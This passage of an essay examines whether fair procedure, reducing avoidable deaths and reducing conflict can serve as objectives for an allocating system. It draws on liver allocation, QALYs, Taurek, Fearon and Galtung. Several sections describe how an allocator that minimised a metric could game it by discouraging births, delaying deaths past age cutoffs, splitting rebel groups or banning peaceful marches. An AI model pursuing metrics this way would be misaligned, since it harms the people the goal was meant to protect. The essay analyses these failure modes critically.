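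### Who chooses, and what a majority may choose

One objection to the fourth position is that people disagree about procedures as much as about weights. In the lung case, the specialists on the committee wanted to wait and the board wanted to act. Heath would give expert officials a good deal of discretion. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' group, objects that the board bypassed the usual public comment before the decision. Another vote could not settle which of them should have the last word, because someone would first have to decide who could vote, which leads to the same regress as Waldo's escalator.

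Inviting everybody to comment doesn't solve this. The Foundation offered supporters a letter template that took one minute to use, and nearly 350 people had sent comments through its site before the final push. That is a legitimate way to campaign, but it makes the number of comments a poor measure of what patients in general think. Some of the people with most at stake may never take part. As Sinha points out, the score covers only patients on the waiting list. A woman whose doctor never refers her for a transplant has no score to appeal against, and may not know there was anything to comment on.

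Defenders can reply that every objective comes from some procedure. If a government doesn't choose an objective, the programmer who sets the weights chooses it instead. People can also accept a procedure without agreeing on why it is right. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a supposedly neutral objective would avoid the problem. It is less comforting to a patient who loses points under a bad rule, because she may die before the network restores them.

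A fair procedure can also produce an unjust result. Most people don't drink heavily, so using a survey to set priorities for kidneys can easily put heavy drinkers last, even though many of them may have an addiction they didn't choose. In the early 1960s, a hospital programme in Seattle had far fewer dialysis machines than patients who needed them, so a small committee of local citizens decided who would be treated. Its members considered factors such as income, education and church involvement. Part of the problem was that they represented respectable opinion in their city fairly well.

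Daniels and Sabin could exclude churchgoing as irrelevant to medical need, but only by deciding what a fair-minded person would count as relevant, which is a moral judgement that a vote can't supply. Others would protect certain rights from any vote, as Heath does with cost-benefit analysis. Both replies are reasonable, and both accept that a good procedure needs some moral commitments from outside it. Very short patients are a small minority, and they might well lose a vote on whether to give them up to 4.72 extra points. The argument for those points, that nobody should die for being small, would be just as strong if they lost.

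## Counting avoidable deaths

Of the proposal's three targets, reducing avoidable deaths looks the easiest to turn into an objective, because governments already publish the number of such deaths. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, keep joint lists of the causes of death they regard as avoidable. An allocating system could try to reduce the official total.

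### What the official lists count

The lists divide avoidable deaths into preventable and treatable ones. A death is *preventable* if public health measures could mainly have prevented the illness or injury, as with most lung cancer. It is *treatable* if timely health care could mainly have stopped the illness from killing the patient. According to Eurostat (2019), the two organisations drew up the lists with an expert group in 2018. Each cause has an age range and a short rationale. Appendicitis, for instance, is on the OECD list for ages 0 to 74 because early detection and appropriate treatment can lower the share of patients who die.

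Eurostat (2026) counted 655,321 preventable and 376,434 treatable deaths in the EU in 2023. The OECD puts the total for 36 countries at over 3 million, an average of 222 per 100,000 people. These figures are useful for comparing countries. Latvia's rate is about three times Italy's, and a disagreement about ethics is unlikely to explain the gap.

But the lists classify deaths by cause, so a woman's death from bowel cancer at 60 counts as treatable even if she saw a good doctor at the first symptom and received every available treatment. The OECD therefore calls the indicators a "starting point" for assessing health systems.

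The classification is also partly conventional. Heart disease caused by narrowed arteries killed 145,689 people under 75 in the EU in 2023. Eurostat counts half of these deaths as preventable and half as treatable, because neither prevention nor treatment clearly matters more. If it counted them all as preventable, the number of treatable deaths would fall by about a fifth. The change would not make any patient healthier, but a minister who funded hospitals according to treatable deaths would have less reason to fund cardiology.

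The choice of causes can also change the total. The OECD reports 1.26 million avoidable deaths in the EU in 2021. More than 860,000 of these were preventable, and COVID-19 accounted for 24 per cent of the preventable deaths. Without COVID-19 on the list, the total would have been about 1.05 million.

About a third of EU deaths before 75 come from causes that count as unavoidable, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. Medical progress can move a cause out of this group. Suppose an untreatable cancer kills 1,000 people a year, and a new drug would save half of them. Once experts add the cancer to the list of avoidable causes, the remaining 500 deaths count as avoidable, so the official total of avoidable deaths rises even though fewer people die. An allocator whose only aim was to keep that total low would have a reason not to develop the drug.

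Preventable deaths also raise the question of how much the state may interfere. Alcohol-specific disorders and poisonings killed 50,593 people under 75 in the EU in 2023. A ban on alcohol might reduce that number, but many people would accept some risk to have a bottle of wine with dinner. The lists don't recommend a ban, but an allocator that minimised the count would have to consider one, and the count would not include what drinkers lost.

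Both organisations stop counting at age 75. The usual reason is that very old people often have several illnesses at once, which makes it harder for doctors to say which one killed them and for statisticians to say that treating it would have helped. The limit also fits the idea of a premature death, since most people in rich countries live past 75. Earlier lists sometimes used much lower limits. The public health researchers Ellen Nolte and Martin McKee counted deaths from leukaemia only up to age 44 and from diabetes only up to 49. ONS, the UK's statistics office, adopted the OECD definition in 2020 and applied it retrospectively to data from 2001 onwards.

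An age limit is sensible for comparing Latvia with Italy, but an objective that included one would give an allocator no reason to treat a 76-year-old's pneumonia.

### Three groups and one budget

Suppose a hospital can afford to treat only one of three groups, and everyone in the other two will die this year. Group A is ten people aged 80, group B is six people aged 30, and group C is seven disabled people aged 30. One way to compare the groups is by quality-adjusted life-years (*QALYs*), which are years of life multiplied by a score for health. Full health scores 1, a state as bad as death scores 0, and states that people judge worse than death score below 0.

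| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years each patient gains | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Health score in those years | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Deaths averted this year | **10** | 6 | 7 |
| Deaths under 75 averted this year | 0 | 6 | **7** |
| Life-years gained | 50 | 240 | **280** |
| QALYs gained | 35 | **216** | 140 |

Taken literally, an instruction to minimise avoidable deaths favours A. Adding the official age limit or counting life-years changes the answer to C, and counting QALYs changes it to B. The patients and their prospects are the same in every row, so the hospital could not decide which row to use by running more medical tests.

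### Whether the numbers should count at all

Every row of the table rests on the assumption that a larger number is better. The American philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, six people will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin to give all six the same chance, but could give the drug to David if David were his friend.

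Taurek argued that nobody in the larger group stands to lose more than David. If five people each have a mild headache, nobody has a headache five times as bad, and Taurek thought that deaths don't add up either. The five might tell David that it would be worse if they died, but it wouldn't be worse for him, and Taurek didn't believe that an outcome could be worse without being worse for someone in particular.

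Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that saving the five gives David's survival the same weight as each of theirs, and that five survivals together outweigh one.

A later argument, which the philosopher Frances Kamm has discussed at length, uses the Pareto principle. Suppose we can save either David or both Ruth and Omar. It would be just as bad if only David died as if only Ruth died. It would be worse if Ruth and Omar both died than if only Ruth died, because Omar would lose his life and nobody would gain. Therefore it would be worse if Ruth and Omar died than if David died.

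Taurek would reject the first step, because he thought David's death was worse for David, Ruth's was worse for Ruth, and there was no neutral position from which to call them equal. A private person with a friend to save can coherently hold this view, but it is much harder to accept from a health service, which would have to toss a coin between saving one patient and saving a million.

But the argument depends on David and Ruth having the same amount to lose. A man of 80 who would miss five years isn't obviously in the same position as a woman of 30 who would miss forty, so the argument can't show that ten patients in A outweigh seven in C.

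Some philosophers prefer a lottery in which every patient has one ticket and the winner's whole group gets the treatment. Group A would then have about a 43 per cent chance, C 30 per cent and B 26 per cent. This gives larger groups a better chance while leaving every group some chance. An allocator that minimises or maximises a total can't do this, because it always picks the group that does best on that total.

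### A fair share of life

In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris discussed one reason to put the young first, the *fair innings* argument, named after a cricketer's turn to bat. On this view, everyone should have the chance to live for a reasonable time, perhaps 70 years. The patients in group A have already had that time, while those in B and C have had less than half of it.

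The fair-innings argument can conflict with counting life-years. If a healthy woman of 80 could gain 15 years and a man of 30 with another illness could gain only 5, a life-years count would favour her and the fair-innings argument would favour him.

The official age limit works like a strict fair-innings rule, counting a death at 74 in full and a death at 75 not at all, though statisticians have other reasons for it. Harris saw the appeal of the fair-innings idea but also thought that a person who wants to go on living has as much to lose at any age. Age is also a crude measure of what somebody has had from life. A man released at 72, after thirty years in prison for a crime he didn't commit, could reasonably say that he hasn't had a fair innings.

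In *Intergenerational Equity* (1997), the health economist Alan Williams proposed a more flexible version. He took quality of life into account and replaced the cut-off with weights that give extra priority to people who can expect fewer QALYs over their whole lives. Suppose the patients in C have been disabled since birth. Each has had 15 QALYs so far and would reach 35 with treatment. Each patient in B has had 27, assuming the same score of 0.9 throughout, and would reach 63. C would rank above B if each of its QALYs counted for about 1.54 times as much as one of B's.

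This weighting is fairer to people with bad health than a simple age limit, but somebody has to choose how steep the weights are. Williams also noticed that the same reasoning gives some priority to men, because they tend to die younger than women, and most health ministers would be reluctant to announce such a priority.

### Whether QALYs discriminate against disabled people

Without such weights, B ranks above C on QALYs even though C has one more patient. Saving someone in B adds 36 QALYs and saving someone in C adds 20, so one life in B counts as much as 1.8 lives in C. In *QALYfying the Value of Life* (1987), Harris called this *double jeopardy*. A disabled person has already had the bad luck of poor health, and under the QALY measure that bad luck then counts as a reason not to save her life.

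American law gives this objection some weight. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, partly because it believed the plan undervalued disabled people's lives. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the programme mainly for older people, from using cost per QALY as a threshold for coverage.

Defenders of QALYs reply that the score measures someone's health, not her worth as a person. They can add that low scores help disabled people in other decisions. A treatment that raised the health of everyone in C from 0.5 to 0.9 for forty years would add 112 QALYs. If the hospital already scored their health at 0.9 to be fair, the treatment would appear to achieve nothing. The objection is therefore much stronger for decisions about whose life to save than for decisions about whose health to improve.

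One response is to count added years at the same quality for everybody. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, publishes a measure of this kind alongside QALYs. If every added year counts as 0.9, C scores 252, B 216 and A 45. But the measure gives the same score to an operation that adds forty years in good health and one that adds forty years in constant pain, even though a patient would certainly prefer the first.

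The result also depends on who assigns the scores. Health services often use scores from members of the public who imagine having a condition, but people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher. C would overtake B if the score for C's patients rose above about 0.77. The patients' own ratings may be better informed, but they may also reflect how well people adapt to conditions they would still give up a lot to avoid. Choosing between the two sets of ratings is partly a decision about whose opinion should count.

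### Older and younger patients who need a liver

The UK had to make a similar choice when it designed its national system for allocating donor livers. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the National Health Service considered giving each liver to the sickest patient, to the one who would live longest afterwards, or to the one who would gain the most extra life from the transplant. It couldn't give all three goals equal weight because "they would each pick a different person".

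The designers chose the third goal, extra life, for NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*. Its stated aims are to gain more life-years from donated livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list. The scheme began on 20 March 2018 and mainly covers livers from donors who died of brain injuries. For each of these livers, a computer predicts how long every suitable adult would survive over the next five years with and without it. The difference is the patient's *Transplant Benefit Score*, and the patient with the highest score usually gets the first offer.

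The five-year limit was set because longer-term data were lacking, but it has a large effect on who gets a liver. Imagine a man of 65 who would live for nine months without a transplant and twelve years with one, and a woman of 30 who would live for two and a half years without a transplant and thirty-five years with one. He would gain a little over 11 years and she would gain more than 32. If only the first five years count, however, he gains 4.25 years and she gains 2.5, so he gets the liver.

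*UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2023) continued an argument over the score that had begun earlier that year. In 2024 members of the same group published a test of how patients of different ages fare under the score. They started with the records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002, and kept the 1,808 who had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list. They combined these records with representative synthetic data to calculate the score's predictions.

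| Median for each age group | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD, a British scale) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 days | 1,317 days |

The two groups were equally ill on the severity scale, but the score gave older patients almost twice the benefit. Both groups' predicted survival after a transplant is fairly close to the maximum of five years, or about 1,826 days, so almost all of the difference comes from how soon they are predicted to die without one. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to receive an offer while still too well to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, a UKELD of 49. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score that high. The severity scales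 used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries, didn't favour either age group.

The score may still be right about what it measures, since an older person may really be more likely to die soon than a younger one with the same blood test results. The researchers suspected biases in the waiting-list data, which are hard to interpret because patients who seem close to death often get a transplant before anyone can see how long they would have lived without it. Their study modelled patients from a single unit, so it is better evidence about how the score works than about how many younger people have died because of it.

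The scheme also did well by its own standards at first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years while survival after a transplant didn't get worse. The later record is more mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that in the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent, and one-year survival after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

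The people who maintain the score have also had to make choices that couldn't be settled by data alone. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) records that an attempt to update the score in 2021 gave "unexpected results". The investigation pointed to the baseline, the year in which the comparison patients had joined the list, and the scheme's advisers agreed to use a later group. In May 2023 officials removed the effect of being in hospital from part of the score, although it was a statistically significant predictor.

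In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups complained that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They also wanted the score to include quality of life. One patient, who received a transplant at 39, had waited more than three years and by the second year could do little except nap on the sofa. The score would count each of those days as a day alive, which would make a transplant look less beneficial.

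An official review has since recommended changes. Its September 2025 draft proposed an appeals process and a score based on need that would not use unadjusted age, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*. The charity supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. It welcomed the draft but insisted that need should include quality of life as well as the risk of death, since its members can be very ill for years without being close to dying.

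In the latest official announcement, the medical director for transplantation said that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation (Manas, 2025, *Medical Director Bulletin*). Rowe appears to be the specialist who co-wrote the critics' 2023 letter. Younger patients may well do better under the new scheme. But it changes the goal from benefit to need, and some older patients who would have received livers under the present score will wait longer.

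### Fewer deaths without saving anyone

An allocator could also reduce the number of deaths by reducing births, which nobody who asked for fewer deaths had in mind. Everyone who is born eventually dies, so having fewer births is the surest way to have fewer deaths over the next 150 years. Counting only deaths below a certain age doesn't remove the problem. If 200 of every 1,000 babies will die of a listed cause before 75, persuading parents to have 900 babies a year instead of 1,000 will eventually prevent 20 "avoidable deaths" a year.

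Official statisticians mostly compare age-adjusted death rates per 100,000 people, which a general fall in births wouldn't lower. But the allocator could lower the rate by discouraging births among families with high rates of inherited disease, or by encouraging sick people to emigrate. If it instead counted only deaths among people already alive, it would have no reason to stop a factory from poisoning a river if the poison would reach the town's wells only after all those people had died.

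Counting life-years instead of avoidable deaths reverses the incentive. A baby who lives to 80 adds 80 life-years, so four extra births would add more than all of group C's extra years. Whoever writes the objective has to decide whether creating a person counts as a benefit, and philosophers disagree deeply about that.

The other unwanted solution is to delay a death until after the measurement period. Averting a death always means postponing it, as Eurostat acknowledges when it defines avoidable deaths as ones that would not have occurred "at this stage" with better policy. A hospital that reports deaths within 30 days of surgery can improve its figures by keeping dying patients on ventilators until day 31. Similarly, if a health service that counts deaths under 75 gives 20 patients aged 74 another six months each, and all of them turn 75 in that time, it removes 20 deaths from the count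 by adding ten years of life in total. Treating group C removes only seven deaths but adds 280 years.

The measurement date matters even for the three groups. Patients in B and C who gain forty years will die at 70, so treating them may not reduce the number of deaths under 75 over the next half-century. Counting life-years handles this problem fairly well, since a short delay in death adds few life-years, but it brings back the problem with births.

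### Cases where the measures agree

The best reply is that the three groups are an artificial example and the usual measures often agree. Suppose the hospital could spend the same money on a vaccine that would save 20 children, each of whom would gain 70 years at a health score of 0.9. The vaccine would avert 20 deaths before age 75 and add 1,400 life-years, or 1,260 QALYs. It does better than A, B and C on every measure in the table, and people who disagree about fair innings or disability can support it without resolving their disagreement.

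Measures sometimes agree where one would expect a conflict. In *Vaccinating the Oldest Against COVID-19 Saves Both the Most Lives and Most Years of Life* (2021), the demographers Joshua Goldstein, Thomas Cassidy and Kenneth Wachter explained that the risk of dying from the disease rose so steeply with age that it outweighed the smaller number of years an old person had left. Suppose 10,000 doses would save either 100 people aged 80, who would each live another 8 years, or 2 people aged 40, who would each live another 40. Vaccinating the older group would save more lives (100 against 2) and more life-years (800 against 80). But if the aim were to minimise deaths under 75, the doses would still go to the 40-year-olds.

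Increasing the supply of a scarce resource is another good case. Between April 2024 and March 2025, UK hospitals transplanted only 309 of the 727 livers donated after the donor's heart had stopped, according to NICE's *Novel life-saving liver procedure recommended, potentially enabling hundreds more transplants*. A procedure that supplies the liver with oxygenated blood before removal could allow about 150 more transplants a year. This would probably be an improvement on any sensible measure, but somebody would still have to decide which patients received the livers.

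A sensible government first funds the options that do well on every measure, because they are easy to defend. The more of them it funds, the more its remaining decisions resemble the one between A, B and C, where the measures disagree. A cautious allocator who acted only when all the measures agreed would still be making a choice that affects waiting patients. In the hospital's case, it would mean treating none of the three groups, and all 23 patients would die.

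## Reducing conflict, and the terms on which it ends

Choosing between groups of patients is hard because treating one group leaves the others to die. Reducing conflict looks easier, since both sides usually lose something in a war. Fearon (1995) makes this idea precise in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and his argument is the best reason to think of conflict as a kind of waste.

### A deal that both sides prefer

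Suppose two towns, Northbank and Southbank, both claim the river between them, and call the river's value 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. Northbank has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and each town would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the river in the war. Northbank can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and Southbank can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives Northbank more than 0.5 but less than 0.7 of the river is better than war for both towns, because it leaves Southbank with more than 0.3.

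More generally, if side 1 would win a war with probability *p* and fighting would inflict losses of *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> on the two sides, both prefer to war any peaceful split that gives side 1 a share between *p* − *c*<sub>1</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>2</sub>. This range has width *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>, so it exists whenever fighting causes any loss.

Fearon accepts that Northbank may win and be glad it fought, but argues that it would have done better to get the same water without any deaths. He assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that leaders don't prefer a gamble to a certain share of the same expected value, and that the parties can divide whatever they are fighting over. These assumptions are fairly mild. He also treats each side as a single person, which is a stronger assumption, because a ruler who gains the river while other people die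 for it may lose little by going to war. Fearon thinks such cases are very important in practice, but he sets them aside to find out why even sensible leaders fight.

### Why wars happen anyway

One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to bluff. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were confident of winning and refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese had much better intelligence, and their chief of staff estimated that they had about a 50% chance of winning if they attacked at once. They could not correct the Russians' mistake by announcing this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

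The other reason is that a side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose the river is worth 1 a year and the towns value a benefit 10 per cent less for each year it is delayed, so that owning the river forever is worth 10 today. A war costs each town 1. Southbank has a 70 per cent chance of winning this year, but Northbank is growing fast, so from next year that chance will be only 20 per cent.

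If Southbank fights now, it can expect 7 − 1 = 6. If it waits, Northbank will soon be strong enough to demand nine-tenths of the water every year. Even if Northbank gives up the whole river this year, Southbank can expect only 1.9 in total. A permanent deal that gave Southbank 65 per cent would be worth 6.5 to Southbank and 3.5 to Northbank, which is better than war for both. But Northbank can't guarantee that it will keep the deal once it is stronger. In Fearon's words, the declining side attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept".

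Fearon is less convinced that some disputes, such as a quarrel over who should be king, are impossible to divide. The parties could in principle take turns or draw lots, and he reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that even when the two sides can't divide the issue, there are deals both prefer to war, and that the difficulty is again commitment.

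A system aimed at reducing conflict could help a great deal with both problems. It might inspect each town's defences in confidence, or control the sluice gates so that neither town could break the agreement. Both towns would have reason to welcome this, whatever they thought of each other's claims.

### Terms that follow strength

Once war is ruled out, though, an instruction to avoid it gives a mediator no reason to prefer one split in the range to another. The towns avoid all the losses of fighting whether Northbank gets 50 per cent of the river or 70 per cent. Again, the Pareto principle does not rank efficient outcomes, but Southbank's farmers might get a harvest with half the water and none with 30 per cent.

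The range also depends on military strength. If Northbank buys better guns and its chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range becomes 0.7 to 0.9. Southbank's people need as much water as before, and their claim to it is just as good. But a mediator who only wants peace can now offer them at most 30 per cent, because Northbank would rather fight than accept less than 70.

Indifference to casualties also improves a side's terms. A cautious mediator might pick the middle of the range, which was 0.6 in the original case. Suppose that Northbank's rulers hardly care about their dead, so that war would cost them only 0.02, while it would cost Southbank 0.18. The range is then 0.58 to 0.78, and the middle is 0.68, so Northbank gets an extra 8 per cent of the river because its rulers care less about their people's deaths.

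A downstream village with no army would do worse still. It can't start a war, so denying it water doesn't increase conflict. Its neighbours might conclude that they should buy guns. Fearon describes small groups, such as the Finns and the Chechens, that may fight a losing war to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. A far-sighted allocator would anticipate these reactions and might refuse to reward threats. But it would then help the village only to discourage others from arming, and would have no reason to help if nobody else was watching.

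### Rules for sharing the gain

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing among mutually beneficial deals. Suppose neither town has an army, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Northbank's benefit from a share *x* of the river is *x*. Southbank's benefit from the rest is √(1 − *x*), because it uses its first gallons for drinking and later ones for lawns.

| Rule | How it chooses | Northbank's share | Northbank's benefit | Southbank's benefit |
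|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Nash | Makes the product of the two gains as large as possible | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Utilitarian | Makes the sum of the two benefits as large as possible | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Each town could get at most 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the share at which *x* equals √(1 − *x*). The product *x*√(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is two-thirds. The sum *x* + √(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is three-quarters, where if a little water were moved either way, one town would lose as much as the other gained.

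All three deals are peaceful and Pareto efficient, and none of the rules favours a town by name. Each deal gives Southbank less than half the water, because a little water already does it a lot of good. A resident who thinks neighbours should share a river equally would reject all three.

The rules also differ in how they treat what a side could get on its own. If Northbank could secure a benefit of 0.3 without any agreement, the Nash rule would raise its share to 0.767, because the rule counts only gains above that fallback. Northbank's share under the utilitarian rule would stay at 0.75. The Nash rule treats the fallback the same whether it comes from a spring on Northbank's own land or from a pipe Northbank stole.

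*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares these rules with a fourth, the egalitarian rule, which makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. In the river example, it gives the same answer as Kalai-Smorodinsky. Each of the four rules has a defect. The utilitarian and egalitarian answers depend on the units used to measure each side's benefit. If we doubled Southbank's figures, the utilitarian rule would give Northbank none of the river, while the egalitarian rule would give it 83 per cent. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky answers wouldn't change. But under the Nash rule a side can end up worse off when there is more to share, and under Kalai-Smorodinsky the choice between two deals can depend on a third that nobody picks. Which defect matters most is partly a judgement about fairness, and sensible mediators can disagree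 about it.

### AI systems with different ideas of fairness

Such disagreements can prevent cooperation altogether. Stastny and colleagues imagine companies that train AI systems separately and then let them negotiate with each other. In their simplest example, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. A system that maximises the total will choose Bach, and one that looks after the worse-off player will choose Stravinsky. If these two systems play each other, they get nothing, even though each follows a respectable principle.

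The researchers also trained agents on a harder game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting coins. The players can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and one player gains more from these than the other. Each player can also collect certain coins of its own colour by itself. Their combined total is highest if they always go for the shared coins. An agent that dislikes inequality will instead expect the less favoured player to take one of its own coins from time to time without being punished.

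On a scale where 1 is ideal by at least one of the two standards, separately trained agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total and 0.95 when both were averse to inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 with the roles one way round and 0.92 with them reversed. The researchers found that agents sometimes mistook the other's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it. This probably explains the gap between the mixed pairs' scores, because a less favoured agent that maximises only the total doesn't seek compensation, so the other agent has nothing to punish.

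Stastny and colleagues then built agents that could follow either standard and would switch when their partner seemed to be using the other one. Making one agent in the bad pairing flexible raised its score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. But a flexible agent ends up following an inflexible partner's standard, so each company has some reason to build an inflexible system and hope that its rivals build flexible ones.

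These were small games in which each agent knew exactly what the other wanted, so they show how the failure can arise but not how often it would in real negotiations. Later proposals still require choosing a rule. Levine and colleagues' formula for simulated agreements, for instance, is based on the Nash rule. Two systems could avoid the Bach problem if both adopted it, but a company whose clients do better under another rule would have a reason to object.

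### What conflict counts leave out

An allocator would also need a way to measure conflict. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a leading source, counts a dispute between a government and an opponent over government or territory as an armed conflict if fighting between them kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. At 1,000 battle deaths it becomes a war. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states*, there were 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, the most since records began in 1946, and 13 of them were wars. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, including some 76,500 in deliberate attacks on civilians.

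The 25-death threshold helps researchers compare countries and years, but it would make a poor target because the deaths must occur between the same two opponents. If a government fights three rebel groups and each fight kills 20 people, the 60 deaths don't count as an active conflict, but they would if the groups merged. An allocator told to reduce the number of conflicts could therefore succeed by persuading rebel groups to split up.

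Counting deaths instead avoids this, but somebody still has to decide which deaths to count. UCDP leaves out unlawful killings inside government facilities, and its figures for conflicts involving states cover only organised opposition. *Violent Political Protest* (Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson, 2022) filled part of the gap with a new category for loosely organised civilians who challenge a state. Other researchers count events, and ACLED's *Raleigh Report* (2025) gives more than 205,400 violent events in a year, and more than 173,900 protests and riots. An allocator that tried to reduce the number of protests and riots would have a reason to ban peaceful marches.

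A count of fighting leaves out rebellions that people were too frightened to start. Suppose one government arrests everyone who tries to organise against it, and its police beat some of them to death in the cells. Nobody takes up arms, so UCDP records no armed conflict, and its rules exclude the deaths in the cells. The government next door lets its opponents organise, and one year 30 people die when separatists attack a barracks, which UCDP records as an armed conflict.

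Dictatorship isn't generally a good way to reduce violence, however. *Political violence in democracies* (2025) calls it well established that democracies experience less political violence than autocracies. A government that wanted fewer battle deaths might therefore benefit from holding free elections. But this finding is about averages, and an allocator that minimised battle deaths would still choose repression wherever it expected repression to lead to fewer deaths.

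### Negative and positive peace

Galtung (1969), in *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, remarked that "peace" easily wins verbal agreement because it is hard to be all-out against it. He worried that if violence were defined narrowly, as one person deliberately injuring or killing another, "highly unacceptable social orders" could count as perfectly peaceful.

He therefore defined violence as whatever keeps people's lives below the level that current knowledge and resources allow. A death from tuberculosis in the eighteenth century wasn't violence, because it may have been unavoidable, but one in 1969 was, even if nobody intended it. He called the harm *structural violence* when it came from how a society distributes things like income and medical care, rather than from an identifiable attacker. *Negative peace* is the absence of direct violence, and *positive peace* also requires the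 absence of structural violence. TRANSCEND's *On Johan Galtung’s Approach to Peace Studies* reports that two years earlier he had defined positive peace differently, as cooperation and integration between societies.

An allocator that aimed at positive peace would not count a silent dictatorship as a success. But it would need to know what people's lives could be like, which is much harder to measure than battle deaths. Galtung counted it as violence when fewer people can read than could have learned to, but not when fewer people are Christian than could have been, because nearly everyone values literacy and many people don't value Christianity. He admitted that relying on consensus was "by no means satisfactory". He also used "social injustice" as another name for structural violence, so an allocator told to minimise structural violence would need a theory of justice.

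Martin Luther King (1963) applied the distinction in *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which he wrote after being jailed during protests against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. Local white clergymen had called the protests untimely. King replied that the white moderate might be a greater obstacle to freedom than the Ku Klux Klan, because the moderate preferred "a negative peace which is the absence of tension" to one that included justice.

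King readily accepted that his movement created tension. Its sit-ins and marches were meant to make a city that had refused to negotiate confront the issue. In Fearon's terms, the protesters made going without an agreement worse for the city, so it would accept terms more favourable to them. Shopkeepers who lose their Easter trade to a boycott have more reason to take down the segregation signs at their lunch counters. An allocator that measured tension from week to week would have recorded the campaign as a failure and might have recommended ending it.

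The earlier calm also depended partly on threats. According to GSDRC's summary of Galtung's *Violence, Peace and Peace Research*, structural violence often rests on the threat of direct violence, and those who benefit from the arrangement try to preserve it when someone challenges it. A Black customer who stayed away from a white lunch counter may have been avoiding a beating, but nobody would have recorded a conflict.

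### Whether order comes first

Defenders of the conflict target can reply that people need order, and someone to enforce it, before they can have justice or anything else they want. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), written in the aftermath of civil war, that nobody has much reason to plant a field if a stronger neighbour can take the crop. Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each prefer most of all to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust a truce.

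Bernard Williams, in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), called securing order, safety and trust the first question of politics, because a society must answer it before it can take up any other. His view is very convincing in a place like El Fasher in Sudan, where massacres followed a paramilitary force's capture of the city in 2025. A mediator who could have prevented them by leaving a warlord in charge of a customs post should probably have done so, even though the warlord had no right to the revenue.

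Other goods depend on order, but it doesn't follow that a government should keep reducing conflict whatever else is lost. Suppose a country has ten deaths a year from political violence and could reduce that to eight by closing half its newspapers. Its farmers can already plant their fields safely, so Hobbes's argument gives them little reason to accept the closures. Someone still has to decide how much freedom two lives a year are worth, just as someone has to weigh deaths in conflict against deaths from other causes.

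It also matters whom the order protects. People can plan only if they can rely on their own safety, and a farmer whom the secret police might arrest for a joke can't rely on his. The political theorist Judith Shklar, in *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989), treated cruelty as the worst evil and feared governments above all, because they have the most power to inflict it. Birmingham had courts, a police force and busy shops in 1963, but racists had bombed so many Black residents' homes that people nicknamed the city "Bombingham". The order that the marchers disturbed hadn't kept the families in those homes safe.

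Hobbes thought almost any government, even a very harsh one, was better than civil war, though he allowed a person to resist someone who came to kill him. An allocator that always chose the quickest peace would side with Hobbes against people who would rather fight a conqueror.

Williams's version is more demanding. He held that a state must be able to justify its power to the people it rules, and that their acceptance doesn't count if the state produced it by force. On this view, a quiet district may be a success, or its residents may be afraid to speak. An allocator would have to find out which, for instance by checking whether residents could start a union or an opposition party without risking arrest.

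## Deciding what counts as waste

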